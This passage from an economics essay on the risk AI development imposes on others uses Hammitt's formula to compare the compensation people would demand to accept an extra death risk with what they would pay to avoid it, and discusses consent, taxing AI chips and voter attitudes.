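AI developers impose a risk on other people, as a polluting factory does on its neighbours, so critics can again argue for measuring the compensation those people would demand.

Hammitt's formula also gives the sum people would need to accept an extra risk of death. At an elasticity of 1, someone with means of $85,000 would need about $192,300 to accept an extra 1 percent risk, more than three times the $58,600 they would pay to remove a risk of that size. Someone with lifetime wealth of $1.7 million would need about $103,500, only 7 percent more than they would pay. The smaller gap is probably more realistic, because people could spread a payment over the rest of their lives. The choice between measuring what people would accept and what they would pay matters more for larger risks. At an elasticity of 3, no sum would compensate even the person with $1.7 million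 for an extra risk above about 8 percent, and some researchers think the danger from AI is greater than that.

Using the compensation people would accept for a risk, instead of what they would pay to avoid it, changes almost nothing for a safety programme, since a 1 in 34,000 change in risk is worth about $294 either way. The choice of measure matters much more for the decision to build dangerous AI. Americans would need about $103,500 each to accept an extra 1 percent risk of death. The total is about $35 trillion, which is more than a year's GDP and more than any company could pay in cash.

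A defender of AI development can reply that the compensation would come as higher incomes and better medicine. The $103,500 is about 6 percent of the person's lifetime wealth, and successful AI might make people richer by far more than that. The reply is good if the gains reach everybody, not just the owners of AI companies.

Using compensation as the measure also puts the cost of safety on the developers. Jones points out that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people that the companies don't pay for, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI is developed, so their full cost includes any lost or delayed benefits of AI.

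Compensating people in full for a risk doesn't mean they consented to it. A worker can turn down a dangerous job, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction, and a developer can't exempt the people who would refuse it at any price. An average of what everyone would accept doesn't show that some people would refuse any amount.

Governments allow some risks that individuals never agreed to, such as pollution from power stations, and elections give them some authority to do so. American voters may not be content with the present pace of AI, since a September 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it. The poll doesn't show what chance of extinction they would accept. Voters can put pressure on companies based in their own country, but most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill live outside the few countries where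 the leading developers work, and have no vote there.
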